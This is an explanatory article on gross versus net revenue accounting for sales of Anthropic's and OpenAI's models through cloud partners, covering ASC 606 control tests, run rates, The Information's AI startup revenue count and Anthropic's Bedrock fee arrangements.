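# How revenue-sharing deals affect the revenue Anthropic and OpenAI report

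## Gross revenue, net revenue and the rule that decides between them

Anthropic develops the large AI models called Claude, and OpenAI develops those behind ChatGPT. Customers can buy access to these models directly from the developer or through a cloud partner, a cloud company (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) that sells the developer's models to its own customers. The cloud companies receive some of the money customers pay, under terms that vary by contract.

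Those terms drew attention in 2026, when both developers were heading towards stock market listings and investors began to compare their revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion, but warned that the figures are not directly comparable. The main reason is that the companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

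### One $100 sale on two income statements

Suppose a customer spends $100 on an AI model through a cloud partner, and the partner keeps a hypothetical $16. The AI company receives $84 whichever accounting method it uses. Under gross reporting, it counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the partner's $16 as an expense. Under net reporting, it counts only the $84 it receives as revenue, and the $16 doesn't appear on its income statement.

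The table below adds two invented costs to the example, $40 for computing and $20 for everything else. It counts the partner's cut as a sales and marketing cost, as Anthropic does according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Gross profit (share of revenue) | $60 (60%) | $44 (52%) |
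| Partner's cut, under sales and marketing | $16 | none |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 |
| Operating profit (share of revenue) | $24 (24%) | $24 (29%) |

Profit is $24 in both columns, and the company has the same amount of cash. Only the measures that involve revenue change. Gross reporting lowers the operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue. It raises the gross margin, because the partner's cut is counted as a sales and marketing cost, which gross margin excludes. A company that reports gross therefore looks larger than one with the same business that reports net, and it looks more or less profitable depending on the margin used.

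Growth in dollars also differs. If sales through the partner double, the gross reporter adds $100 of revenue and the net reporter adds $84. Percentage growth is the same for both as long as the partner's cut and the mix of direct and partner sales stay fixed, but a young company's mix rarely does. If a company has $100 of direct sales and $100 of partner sales in its first year, then $100 and $300 in its second, its gross revenue rises 100%, from $200 to $400, and its net revenue rises 91%, from $184 to $352. Valuations can differ as well. At, say, ten times revenue, investors would pay $1,000 for the gross reporter in the table and $840 for the net reporter, although both make $24 of profit.

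### The test of control

Under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the facts of a sale, not the company's preference, determine whether it reports gross or net revenue. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the relevant rules in ASC 606, its section on revenue from contracts with customers. FASB (2016) set out the part that applies when another party helps to provide what the customer buys.

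The company first identifies the specific good or service that the customer is buying, then decides whether it controls that good or service before the customer gets it. It has control if it can direct the use of the good or service and obtain substantially all of the remaining benefits from it. If it has control, the company is the principal and reports the sale gross. Otherwise it is an agent that arranges for someone else to supply the customer, and it reports only its fee or commission as revenue.

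Control can be hard to see in a service that nobody ever holds in stock, so FASB lists three indicators of it:

- The company is primarily responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, which usually includes answering for its quality.
- The company carries inventory risk. It has bought the good or service, or committed itself to buying it, before it has a customer, or it must take the good back if the customer returns it.
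- The company is free to set the price. FASB adds a caution here, since an agent may also have some room to adjust prices.

The worked examples in the same text show how these indicators can conflict. In one, a reseller agrees to buy a fixed number of airline tickets, must pay for them even if it can't resell them, and sets its own prices. The airline flies the plane and is liable for problems with the flight. FASB nevertheless treats the reseller as the principal, because the customer is buying a right to a seat and the reseller controls that right once it commits to buying the ticket. The reseller therefore reports the full ticket price as revenue.

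In a second example, the seller reports net revenue instead of gross. A website sells a $100 voucher for a restaurant meal that would normally cost $200, and keeps 30% of the price. The website buys no vouchers in advance, and a voucher does not exist until a customer gets it, so the website never controls one. It is therefore an agent, and its revenue is $30.

In a third example, a company sells office maintenance and hires contractors only after a customer has signed. This avoids most of the inventory risk, but the company is still the principal because it can direct the contractors, is responsible to the customer for their work and sets the price. So a company can fail one indicator and still have control. According to RevenueHub, an accounting reference site, the indicators do not override the test of control, the list is not exhaustive, and applying the indicators can take significant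 judgment.

FASB also removed two older indicators in 2016: whether the company earns its money as a commission, and whether it bears the loss when a customer fails to pay. The first removal matters for AI sales because a cloud partner may take a percentage of each sale, as an agent would, but that is no longer a listed indicator that the partner is an agent.

### Why similar companies reach different answers

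In a sale through a cloud partner, either the AI company or the partner could be the principal. If the AI company is the principal, the partner is its agent, and the $100 sale gives the AI company $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. If the partner is the principal, the partner is the one selling to the customer. The AI company is then a supplier to the partner, and its revenue is the $84 that the partner pays it. (An AI company that reports net is therefore not usually an agent in the strict sense. It has concluded that somebody else made the sale.)

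The indicators are inconclusive. The AI company trained the model, and a customer who gets poor output may blame the AI company for it. But the partner may run the model in its own data centres, bill customers and handle their calls when the service goes down. Nobody keeps a stock of model output, so the closest thing to inventory is computing capacity that one of the two companies has paid for in advance. A contract can let either company set the price. FASB accepts that an indicator may matter more or less depending on the service and the terms of the contract.

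Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, told Axios that the choice between gross and net revenue depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She said that two companies with the same business model can "come to a different conclusion" because their customer contracts differ and their teams made different arguments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

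The analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, calls both positions defensible but writes that Anthropic's method "inflates" its headline figures relative to companies that report net. These claims are consistent, because one permitted method can produce a larger number than another. But "inflates" can also suggest that the larger number is wrong. That stronger claim would need an argument that Anthropic does not control the service before the customer gets it, and the size of the gap between the two methods is not evidence either way.

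Companies apply the test separately to each good or service, so calling one company a gross reporter and the other a net reporter is also a little imprecise. In FASB's example, a recruitment firm is the principal for its own interviews and background checks but an agent for a database licence it bills to the same customer. OpenAI likewise reports its direct sales in full and only some of its partner sales net.

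The best-known case of a company changing how it reports revenue while going public is Groupon, which sold discount coupons for restaurants and shops. Primack (2011), in *No discount*, reported that its June 2011 filing showed 2010 revenue of $713 million and a net loss of $413 million. The revenue included money that Groupon passed on to merchants, typically $5 of a $10 coupon according to Pepitone, in *Groupon's $835 million accounting oopsie*. The SEC objected, and Groupon filed again in September. Associated Press (2011) gave the new 2010 revenue as $312.9 million instead of $713.4 million, a fall of 56%, with hardly any change in the loss. In a letter to the SEC on Groupon's behalf, Gavin derived the same figure by subtracting $432.4 million of merchant fees from $745.3 million of gross billings in 2010. Groupon continued to publish gross billings, reporting $1.2 billion alongside revenue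 of $492.2 million for the last quarter of 2011. The case is a limited guide to the AI companies because it fell under an older rule, which Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* describes as a test of risks and rewards rather than control. Groupon was also selling meals that other businesses cooked, which puts it closer to the cloud partner's position than to Anthropic's.

### Partners' cuts, revenue shares and computing bills

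The partner's cut is one of several payments from AI companies to cloud companies. They are easy to mix up because a single cloud company may receive all of them.

In a revenue share, one company agrees to pay another a set part of its sales. OpenAI has owed Microsoft a share of the sales OpenAI makes itself. According to The Decoder, that share is 20% of revenue, and OpenAI reports its revenue before deducting it. If OpenAI sells a $100 subscription on its own website, it records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. The customer buys from OpenAI and Microsoft plays no part in supplying that customer, so nobody has to work out which company is the principal.

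AI companies rent the machines that train and run their models, and they owe the rent whether a customer came through a partner or bought directly, so it is an operating cost under both gross and net reporting. It is also by far the largest of these payments. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue for the quarter, according to the investor research site Sacra. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, the journalist Luis Rijo (2026) counted at least $269 billion of future computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell Claude. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and also one of its investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

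If the partner that keeps $16 of the $100 sale also supplies the $40 of computing, it takes in $56 in total. The AI company's revenue still isn't $44, because the $40 is a supplier's bill for something it needs to serve the customer, and companies don't subtract such bills from revenue. The choice between gross and net applies only to the $16.

Retained revenue is a more useful figure for comparing the two companies. It is what remains after partners' cuts and revenue shares, but before computing and all other costs. On the $100 partner sale, retained revenue is $84 whether the sale is reported gross or net. On OpenAI's $100 subscription, it is $80, although OpenAI reports $100. Net reporting makes reported revenue equal retained revenue on partner sales, but it doesn't subtract the revenue share a company owes on its own sales, so a company that reports partner sales net can still report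 much more revenue than it retains.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

Most of the figures in the public argument are run rates, also called annualised revenue, which are recent sales scaled up to a full year. A run rate is a company's own measure, and no auditor checks it. It differs from recognised revenue, which is what a company records for a past period under the accounting rules.

The two companies calculate run rates in much the same way. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions times 12. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a more exact formula for Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds its monthly subscription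 income multiplied by 12. Under this formula, a company with $100 million of usage sales in 28 days and $20 million a month in subscriptions would announce a run rate of $1.54 billion.

The usage part of that sum is less certain, because customers who pay by usage can spend less next month and an unusually busy four-week period counts thirteen times. When a company is growing fast, though, the run rate tends to understate the coming year's revenue because it leaves out further growth.

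Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Patience gives figures of $14 billion for February and $19 billion for March. The recognised revenue figures are those Rijo reports from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it lists its shares.

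| Period | Recognised revenue | Scaled to a full year | Run rates for the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $4.6 billion | about $9 billion at year end |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | over $30 billion in early April, over $47 billion in May |

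Growth is enough to explain why the run rate in the first row is about twice the year's revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion in December 2024, by Patience's account, and about $9 billion a year later. If it had risen in a straight line, its average over 2025, and so the year's revenue, would have been $5 billion, compared with about $3.6 billion if it had grown by a constant percentage each month. The recognised $4.585 billion lies between the two. The quarterly rows fit about as well as rounded announcements allow. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue then reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, which scales to $68 billion a year.

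Comparisons become unreliable when they mix the two measures or different dates. OpenAI's recognised revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to audited figures that the writer Ed Zitron made public and Cape Fear Advisors cites. That is nearly three times Anthropic's. By about March 2026, OpenAI's lead was much narrower, with a run rate of $25 billion against Anthropic's $19 billion. Each comparison is fair for its own date, but it would be meaningless to put Anthropic ahead by comparing its March run rate with OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

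Anthropic's recognised revenue includes its partners' cuts, just as its run rates do. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the S-1 also books sales through cloud marketplaces gross. Patience expected the gap between Anthropic's run rate and the income statement in its S-1 to be the most discussed line in the filing. He advised investors to work from net revenue, but they cannot get that figure just by switching from run rates to recognised revenue.

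## The Information's May 2026 count of AI startup revenue

On 17 May 2026, Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that 34 leading AI startups had annualised revenue of nearly $80 billion, or $6.6 billion a month, up 112% in six months. Their count adds up run rates without deducting OpenAI's revenue share or the cuts that Anthropic's partners take. Anthropic and OpenAI took in about 89% of the total, up 4.5 percentage points from their share of the same group six months earlier, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI, Anthropic's Share of AI Startup Revenues Grows to 89%* (2026).

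Those percentages imply that the 34 companies had a combined run rate of about $38 billion in November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate then grew by about 123%, to $71 billion, while that of the other 32 grew by about 50%, from just under $6 billion to just under $9 billion. Some of those 32 grew much faster. Hwang, a reporter at the Korean news site DigitalToday, writes that Cognition, which makes a coding tool, went from about $73 million in June 2025 to more than $500 million. The voice company ElevenLabs and the search company Perplexity also passed $500 million, as the coding company Cursor already had.

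### Which companies the count covers

The 34 companies sell AI models or applications that run on them. Hwang reports that the count excludes listed companies, such as Google and Microsoft, and startups that rent out Nvidia chips. Excluding chip rental is sensible because it is a cost of running AI models, and counting it would mix suppliers' charges with sales to the people who use AI.

Leaving out listed companies has a larger effect on the 89%. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* cites The Information's estimate that Microsoft has made at least $6 billion from its Copilot applications, which run partly on OpenAI models that Microsoft uses for free. If that were one year's revenue, adding it would lower Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share from 89% to about 83%. Google also sells its Gemini models, and a dozen large software firms, including Salesforce and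 ServiceNow, are on track to make billions of dollars a year from AI features. The 89% is a share of the revenue of private startups that The Information selected as leading ones, though MediaPost describes it as a share of "the market".

In earlier editions of the count, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share fell slightly before its 4.5-point rise, although the editions may not cover the same companies. In mid-2025 The Information put the total at just over $15 billion, with OpenAI at $10 billion and Anthropic at $3 billion, or roughly 87% between them. DigitalToday later reported a share of nearly 85%, which matches the starting point of the rise. The companies counted will keep changing. Fortune (2026) reported in June on SpaceX's deal to buy Cursor, which would remove one of the largest application startups from the group and raise the leaders' share even if neither sold anything more.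 Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 would, on a strict reading of the rule, remove the largest company in the group.

### Anthropic at about $40 billion and OpenAI at about $31 billion

MediaPost quotes the original article as giving Anthropic "about half" of the $80 billion and adding that its revenue had recently passed OpenAI's. That puts Anthropic at about $40 billion and leaves about $31 billion for OpenAI. A summary that gives OpenAI the larger figure reverses the two companies. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* also puts Anthropic ahead. Anthropic later reported revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*.

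The same results allow a rough check on the amounts. The two companies' second-quarter revenue scales to $73 billion a year, close to the count's $71 billion. The split matches less closely, at about $46 billion for Anthropic and $27 billion for OpenAI, while the count gives Anthropic $40 billion. Timing easily explains Anthropic's lower figure in the count. Its run rate rose by more than half between early April and May, so a figure from a few weeks before publication would already have been out of date.

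OpenAI's $31 billion looks high, possibly because "about half" was a loose description of Anthropic's share. If Anthropic had 55% of the total, or $44 billion, OpenAI would have had $27 billion. OpenAI's run rate also seems to have been ahead of its recognised revenue earlier in the year. The Information gave a run rate of $25 billion for February, while The Next Web's figures imply first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year. The combined figure is therefore more reliable than the figure for either company, and the 89% depends only on the combined figure.

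### How much revenue sharing changes the 89%

The article included a caveat about revenue sharing, which the summaries word with varying strength. MediaPost calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures "somewhat inflated", Hwang writes that they may be overstated, and The Decoder calls them inflated without qualification. All three cite the two companies' payments to cloud companies as the reason. The mid-2025 edition gave a similar warning and noted that Anthropic owed a higher percentage than OpenAI's 20%, but only on sales made through its partners.

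We can test the caveat simply by subtracting a fifth from OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and nothing from the other 32 startups'. This is deliberately harsh on the two leaders. A fifth is about right for OpenAI if the full 20% applies, but a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by only about 6–10%. The test also assumes that the other startups share none of their revenue.

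The leaders' revenue then falls from $71.2 billion to $57.0 billion. The others stay at $8.8 billion, so the total falls to $65.8 billion and the leaders' share drops from 89% to 87%. In general, if the leaders start with a share *s* of the total and lose a fraction *c* of their revenue, their new share is *s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*). The table shows the results for larger cuts and for a more realistic case that uses the top of Axios' range for Anthropic and the full 20% for OpenAI.

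| Taken off the leaders' revenue | Leaders | All 34 startups | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $71.2 billion | $80.0 billion | 89% |
| 10% for Anthropic, 20% for OpenAI | $61.0 billion | $69.8 billion | 87% |
| A fifth for both | $57.0 billion | $65.8 billion | 87% |
| A third for both | $47.5 billion | $56.3 billion | 84% |
| Half for both | $35.6 billion | $44.4 billion | 80% |

Deducting a fifth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue lowers their 89% share by only a couple of points, because they make up most of the total and the cut shrinks both sides of the fraction. But it removes $14 billion, more than the other 32 startups earn combined, so the $80 billion total considerably overstates the money AI startups keep.

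Revenue sharing doesn't explain the rise in the leaders' share either. If we subtract a fifth of their revenue at both dates, their share rises from about 81% to 87%, slightly more than the published increase. The deals could have produced the rise only if the leaders had begun passing on a much larger part of their sales during those six months.

Cutting either company's revenue by a fifth would also leave the ranking unchanged. If OpenAI lost a fifth, it would still have about $25 billion, nearly three times as much as the other 32 startups combined. If Anthropic alone lost a fifth, it would still lead OpenAI, though only by $32 billion to $31 billion on the count's rough split. In April, The Information judged that Anthropic was probably ahead after allowing for differences in how the two companies account for partner sales.

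### Counting the same money twice

The $80 billion also counts some revenue twice, because some of the 34 startups are customers of others. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $20, and Cursor pays Anthropic $15 to use Claude for the work. Cursor reports $20 of revenue and Anthropic reports $15. Both are correct, but the count includes $35 when only $20 came from outside the group.

When Amazon keeps part of a Claude sale under a revenue-sharing deal, the count includes that money only once, in Anthropic's revenue, because Amazon is outside the group of startups counted. Correcting for revenue sharing lowers the estimate of what the leading startups keep, while correcting for double counting lowers the estimate of what customers outside the group spent.

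Palazzolo raised the problem herself the day after publication, in an episode of The Information's daily programme, *BlackRock Weighs $10B Investment in SpaceX IPO, Microsoft's GitHub Alarm* (2026). She said that many companies in the analysis buy from the large model developers and spend more on models as their revenue grows. DigitalToday, reporting on the earlier edition, named Cursor and Perplexity as two companies that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

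Removing the overlap lowers the total by the same amount whichever company's revenue is reduced, but the choice affects the leaders' share. In the Cursor example, subtracting the $15 from Anthropic's revenue would leave only what Anthropic sells outside the group, and the leaders' share would fall. If the $15 were subtracted from Cursor's revenue instead, leaving the $5 it has after paying for the model, the leaders' share would rise.

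The second method suits the argument investors have drawn from the count. According to Hwang, The Information wrote that the rising share could support the view that model companies, not application companies, will capture most of the value in AI software. Hwang and The Decoder list the venture capital firm Sequoia among those who hold this view, but MediaPost attributes the opposite view to the firm. The 89% is too low if the question is how much money application startups have left after paying for models.

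There is no public figure for the overlap across all 34 companies, but we can estimate a rough limit from the count. The 32 smaller startups had about $8.8 billion of revenue. If they had paid all of it to Anthropic and OpenAI, the true total would be $71 billion instead of $80 billion. The leaders' share would be about 88% if the overlap were subtracted from their revenue, and 100% if it were subtracted from the smaller startups' revenue. Even if the leaders also lost a fifth of their revenue to cloud companies, their share would be about 85% under the first method.

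The overlap is probably well below $8.8 billion, since companies such as ElevenLabs have their own models and every startup has other costs. But $8.8 billion isn't a strict limit, because startups can spend investors' money on models as well as their own revenue. Newcomer reported that when Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had around 150 employees, serving Cursor's customers cost more than they paid, mainly because some individual subscribers ran up large computing bills that Cursor had to pay to Anthropic. Wen Sang, co-founder of the application startup Genspark, told The Information's programme that companies like Genspark were subsidising their customers' use of AI and paying the leading model developers a premium. Genspark's run rate was $250 million at the end of March.

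The few figures available for individual customers are partial. A 2025 press report, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, attributes about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's then $4 billion in annualized revenue to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns GitHub, so only Cursor's share would count as overlap. Even the full $1.2 billion would have been no more than 8% of the roughly $15 billion that The Information counted in mid-2025.

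Sacra's *Anthropic* reports, citing Anthropic's IPO filing, that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together accounted for about 25%. At a run rate of $40 billion, the 10% ceiling means that Cursor, or any other single startup, was paying Anthropic at most about $4 billion a year, but it gives little indication of the likely amount.

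The overlap may also shrink as a share of application startups' revenue. Palazzolo said some of them now adapt free, openly available models to spend less with the large developers. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, which built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a customer uses that model, Cursor still records the sale, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI records a second one.

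## Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who buy Claude through a cloud partner. Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock, its cloud service for models from several developers. Google sells it on Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Microsoft sells it on Foundry. Anthropic's share of each sale depends on its contracts with the three companies. Those contracts are largely confidential, but press reports and Anthropic's prospectus give enough detail to trace the payments on Bedrock and estimate the partners' overall share.

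### A Claude sale on Bedrock

Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, give the most detailed account of how Bedrock works. They write for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Combined with what Anthropic tells investors about its pricing, their account gives these steps:

1. A business with an Amazon cloud account selects Claude on Bedrock. Bedrock's public terms name Anthropic as the seller, and Anthropic's own terms govern how the customer may use the model.
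2. The customer pays by usage, at a price that Anthropic says it sets.
3. Amazon runs Claude on machines in its own data centres.
4. Amazon adds the charge to the customer's cloud bill and collects the money.
5. Amazon owes Anthropic for the sale. Anthropic owes Amazon an infrastructure fee for the computing and a distribution fee for bringing in the sale.

The partner's cut consists only of the distribution fee. Anthropic records the infrastructure fee with its other computing costs, in a category that includes the cost of serving customers "through partner channels", according to S-1 passages quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026).

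Customers pay Amazon, which then pays Anthropic, and some of the money may never reach Anthropic as cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that could not convert into shares without taking Amazon above its 12% ownership cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to subtract them from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If those agreements include Bedrock, Anthropic would receive part of its Bedrock income as cancelled debt, but its revenue would be the same.

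The arrangement gives Anthropic access to Amazon's customers and to computing capacity that it doesn't have to rent years in advance, though it pays more for that capacity. Amazon takes the risk that customers won't use the machines it has set aside. In return, Amazon earns much more than it would by renting them out. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock's operating margin was about 55% in the first quarter of 2026.

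### How Google and Microsoft differ

Anthropic set up the same kind of arrangement with Google, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so the steps on Vertex AI are probably similar. The main difference they report is that Google has added much less capacity for selling Claude than Amazon has, partly because it needs machines for its own Gemini models, which it sells on the same platform.

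Microsoft is the newest of the three partners. It had only recently started to sell Claude when SemiAnalysis published its account in May 2026, and the prospectus figures for 2025 count only sales through Amazon and Google. Its terms are also the least known. The terms for Amazon's Bedrock are weak evidence about who counts as the seller of Claude on Microsoft's Foundry, because the accounting test depends on the contract and Microsoft's may differ.

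All three companies also buy Claude for their own use or to build into their own products, as Zinner notes. When Microsoft uses Claude in one of its applications, for example, Microsoft is the customer. Anthropic makes these sales directly, so it doesn't have to choose between gross and net reporting.

### A share of profit or a share of sales

In one of two published descriptions of Amazon's cut, The Information reported in February 2026 that roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon had gone to Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026). Gross profit here means what customers pay minus the cost of running Claude on Amazon's servers. The $80 billion in the headline is a forecast of those running costs at all three clouds, excluding the partners' cuts.

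Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock and the computing costs $40. Amazon takes half of the $60 gross profit, or $30. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, $40 of computing costs and a $30 distribution fee, which leaves $30 for everything else. Its retained revenue, before computing costs, is $70.

Under a profit share, Anthropic's retained revenue falls when Claude becomes cheaper to run. If Anthropic cuts the cost of running Claude from $40 to $20, the gross profit rises to $80 and Amazon's cut to $40. Retained revenue falls from $70 to $60, although Anthropic has $40 left after costs instead of $30. The gap between gross and net revenue therefore widens, and a company that reported net revenue would show lower revenue even though its business had improved.

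SemiAnalysis instead describes the deal as a flat infrastructure fee plus a share of revenue, with performance hurdles when usage or spending passes certain levels. The two formulas may give similar results in practice. With a flat fee, nearly all of each extra dollar of sales from the same machines is gross profit. If passing a hurdle also raises Amazon's share, which seems to be the purpose, Amazon's cut grows with Anthropic's profitability under either description.

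The prospectus offers some evidence that partners' cuts depend on profit. In a passage Haranas quotes, Anthropic warns that its sales, marketing and partnerships expenses may fluctuate as a percentage of revenue with, among other things, "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". The cost of running Claude wouldn't affect an advertising budget or a partner's cut set at a fixed percentage of sales.

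The reported formula is for Amazon alone. Google and Microsoft may have negotiated other terms.

### What the partners received in 2025

Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) summarised the figures for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees, or 16 cents for each dollar of those sales.

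Those fees were about 7.7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. If the company had reported its partner sales net, its revenue would have been about $4.23 billion. The difference is modest compared with Anthropic's growth, since its revenue had increased twelvefold in a year.

The Information's earlier projection for the cloud companies' cut in 2025, about $360 million according to PYMNTS, was close. Its figure of $1.3 million for 2024 looks too low. Anthropic reported that fees to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025, so if the 2025 total was $351 million, the 2024 total was about $10 million.

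### The higher rate in the first half of 2026

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.286 billion total.

The S-1 passages in Haranas imply that Anthropic's fees to channel partners were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The fees were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025, an increase that the article's headline gives as the total. The fees in the first half of 2025 were at most $120 million, because that was all Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships combined.

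The annual revenue figures in the table are from the S-1, as Rijo reports them. I calculated the other 2024 and 2026 amounts from the percentages and increases above.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $386 million | $4.585 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Sales through clouds | about $124 million | $2.16 billion | about $7.8 billion |
| Clouds' share of revenue | 32% | 47% | 48% |
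| Fees to partners | about $10 million | $351 million | $2.7–2.8 billion |
| Fees per dollar of cloud sales | about 8 cents | 16 cents | about 35 cents |
| Fees as a share of all revenue | about 3% | 7.7% | about 17% |

The partners' rate more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Part of the increase could be an error, because the calculation assumes that all the channel fees went to cloud companies. Anthropic also works with consulting firms that help businesses adopt Claude, and Haranas treats these firms as the main channel partners. Haranas also writes that the sales and marketing total excludes spending on Amazon and Google, but it excludes only the spending on computing. Reuters included the cloud companies' distribution fees in sales and marketing. Consulting firms probably received little of the $2.7 billion, since Anthropic initially committed $100 million to its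 partner network for 2026. Subtracting that whole amount lowers the rate by only about a cent.

Microsoft's arrival can't explain the increase either. If Amazon and Google had still received 16 cents per dollar and Microsoft had handled a fifth of cloud sales, Microsoft would have needed about $1.11 of every dollar it sold to bring the average to 35 cents. So Amazon or Google, or both, must have received a larger share of each sale than before.

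A profit share would produce roughly this pattern. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers was 38% in 2025 and had reached the low to mid 60s by spring 2026. Half of 38% is 19 cents per dollar, compared with the 16 cents Anthropic paid. Half of 60–65% is 30–33 cents, compared with about 35. The match is approximate because the margins are outsiders' estimates for the whole company, while the formula is for Amazon alone. A fixed percentage of sales would not fit unless the partners had renegotiated it.

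The 2024 figures fit less well. SemiAnalysis puts that year's margin at minus 94%, meaning Anthropic spent almost twice as much running its models as customers paid. That would have left no profit to share, yet Anthropic paid partners about 8 cents per dollar. Either its cloud sales were more profitable than the rest of its business, or the deals also included a payment based on sales, as SemiAnalysis describes.

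The accounting method matters more at the higher rate. The Information forecast in February that partners' cuts would come to roughly a tenth of revenue, not far from the 7.7% of 2025. In the first half of 2026 they came to about 17%, so net reporting would have lowered revenue from $16.3 billion to $13.5 billion. Anthropic paid partners well over $1.9 billion in those six months, the amount forecast for all of 2026.

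### Anthropic's case for reporting the full sale

Anthropic counts the full value of cloud marketplace contracts as revenue. It argues that it is the principal in these sales because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. 龙 reports that Anthropic takes this position in the prospectus, and Anthropic gave the same answer when Reuters asked about OpenAI's criticism of its method.

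The Bedrock terms support that position because they name Anthropic as the seller and require customers to follow Anthropic's rules when using Claude. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it contracts directly with customers whose payments the cloud providers collect. These facts are relevant to control because they make Amazon look like a company Anthropic has hired to host Claude and collect payment.

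Amazon's role in running the model doesn't rule this out. Anthropic can argue that Amazon is its contractor, like those in FASB's office maintenance example. Anthropic pays Amazon for the computing and records the bill as its own cost. It also has reason to limit Amazon's access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how Claude behaves. SemiAnalysis says that ideally the cloud company can run a model but has little or no access to its weights. A company in that position could hardly direct the use of Claude for its own purposes.

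Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing capacity or promote Claude. This risk also supports Anthropic's case, because the warning would make little sense if the cloud companies set those prices themselves.

Whether Anthropic carries inventory risk is harder to judge. It has promised to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Zinner. An amended filing a week later raised the Google figure to about $121.3 billion, Rijo reports. A company that has paid for capacity before it has customers carries something like inventory risk. But it is unclear how much of the computing behind cloud sales counts towards those minimums. Anthropic also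 uses Bedrock partly to get capacity without a long rental contract, as SemiAnalysis describes it, so Amazon carries the risk for that capacity.

### The case that the clouds make the sale

A critic can conclude from the same facts that the customer is buying from Amazon. The customer had an Amazon account before it tried Claude, and it chose Bedrock for Amazon's security, compliance checks and single bill. Amazon's machines produce every answer, and Amazon sends the invoice. On this view, Anthropic supplies one component of Amazon's service, and the clause naming Anthropic as the seller is a legal label the two companies agreed on.

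Anthropic's own description of the partnerships lends the critic some support. Anthropic tells investors that selling through the three cloud providers lets it reach their existing customers on a scale that it believes no single organisation could easily match. One of the criteria that McKenna, the accounting professor, gave Axios was control of the client relationship, and a customer that Amazon found, bills and supports looks like Amazon's client.

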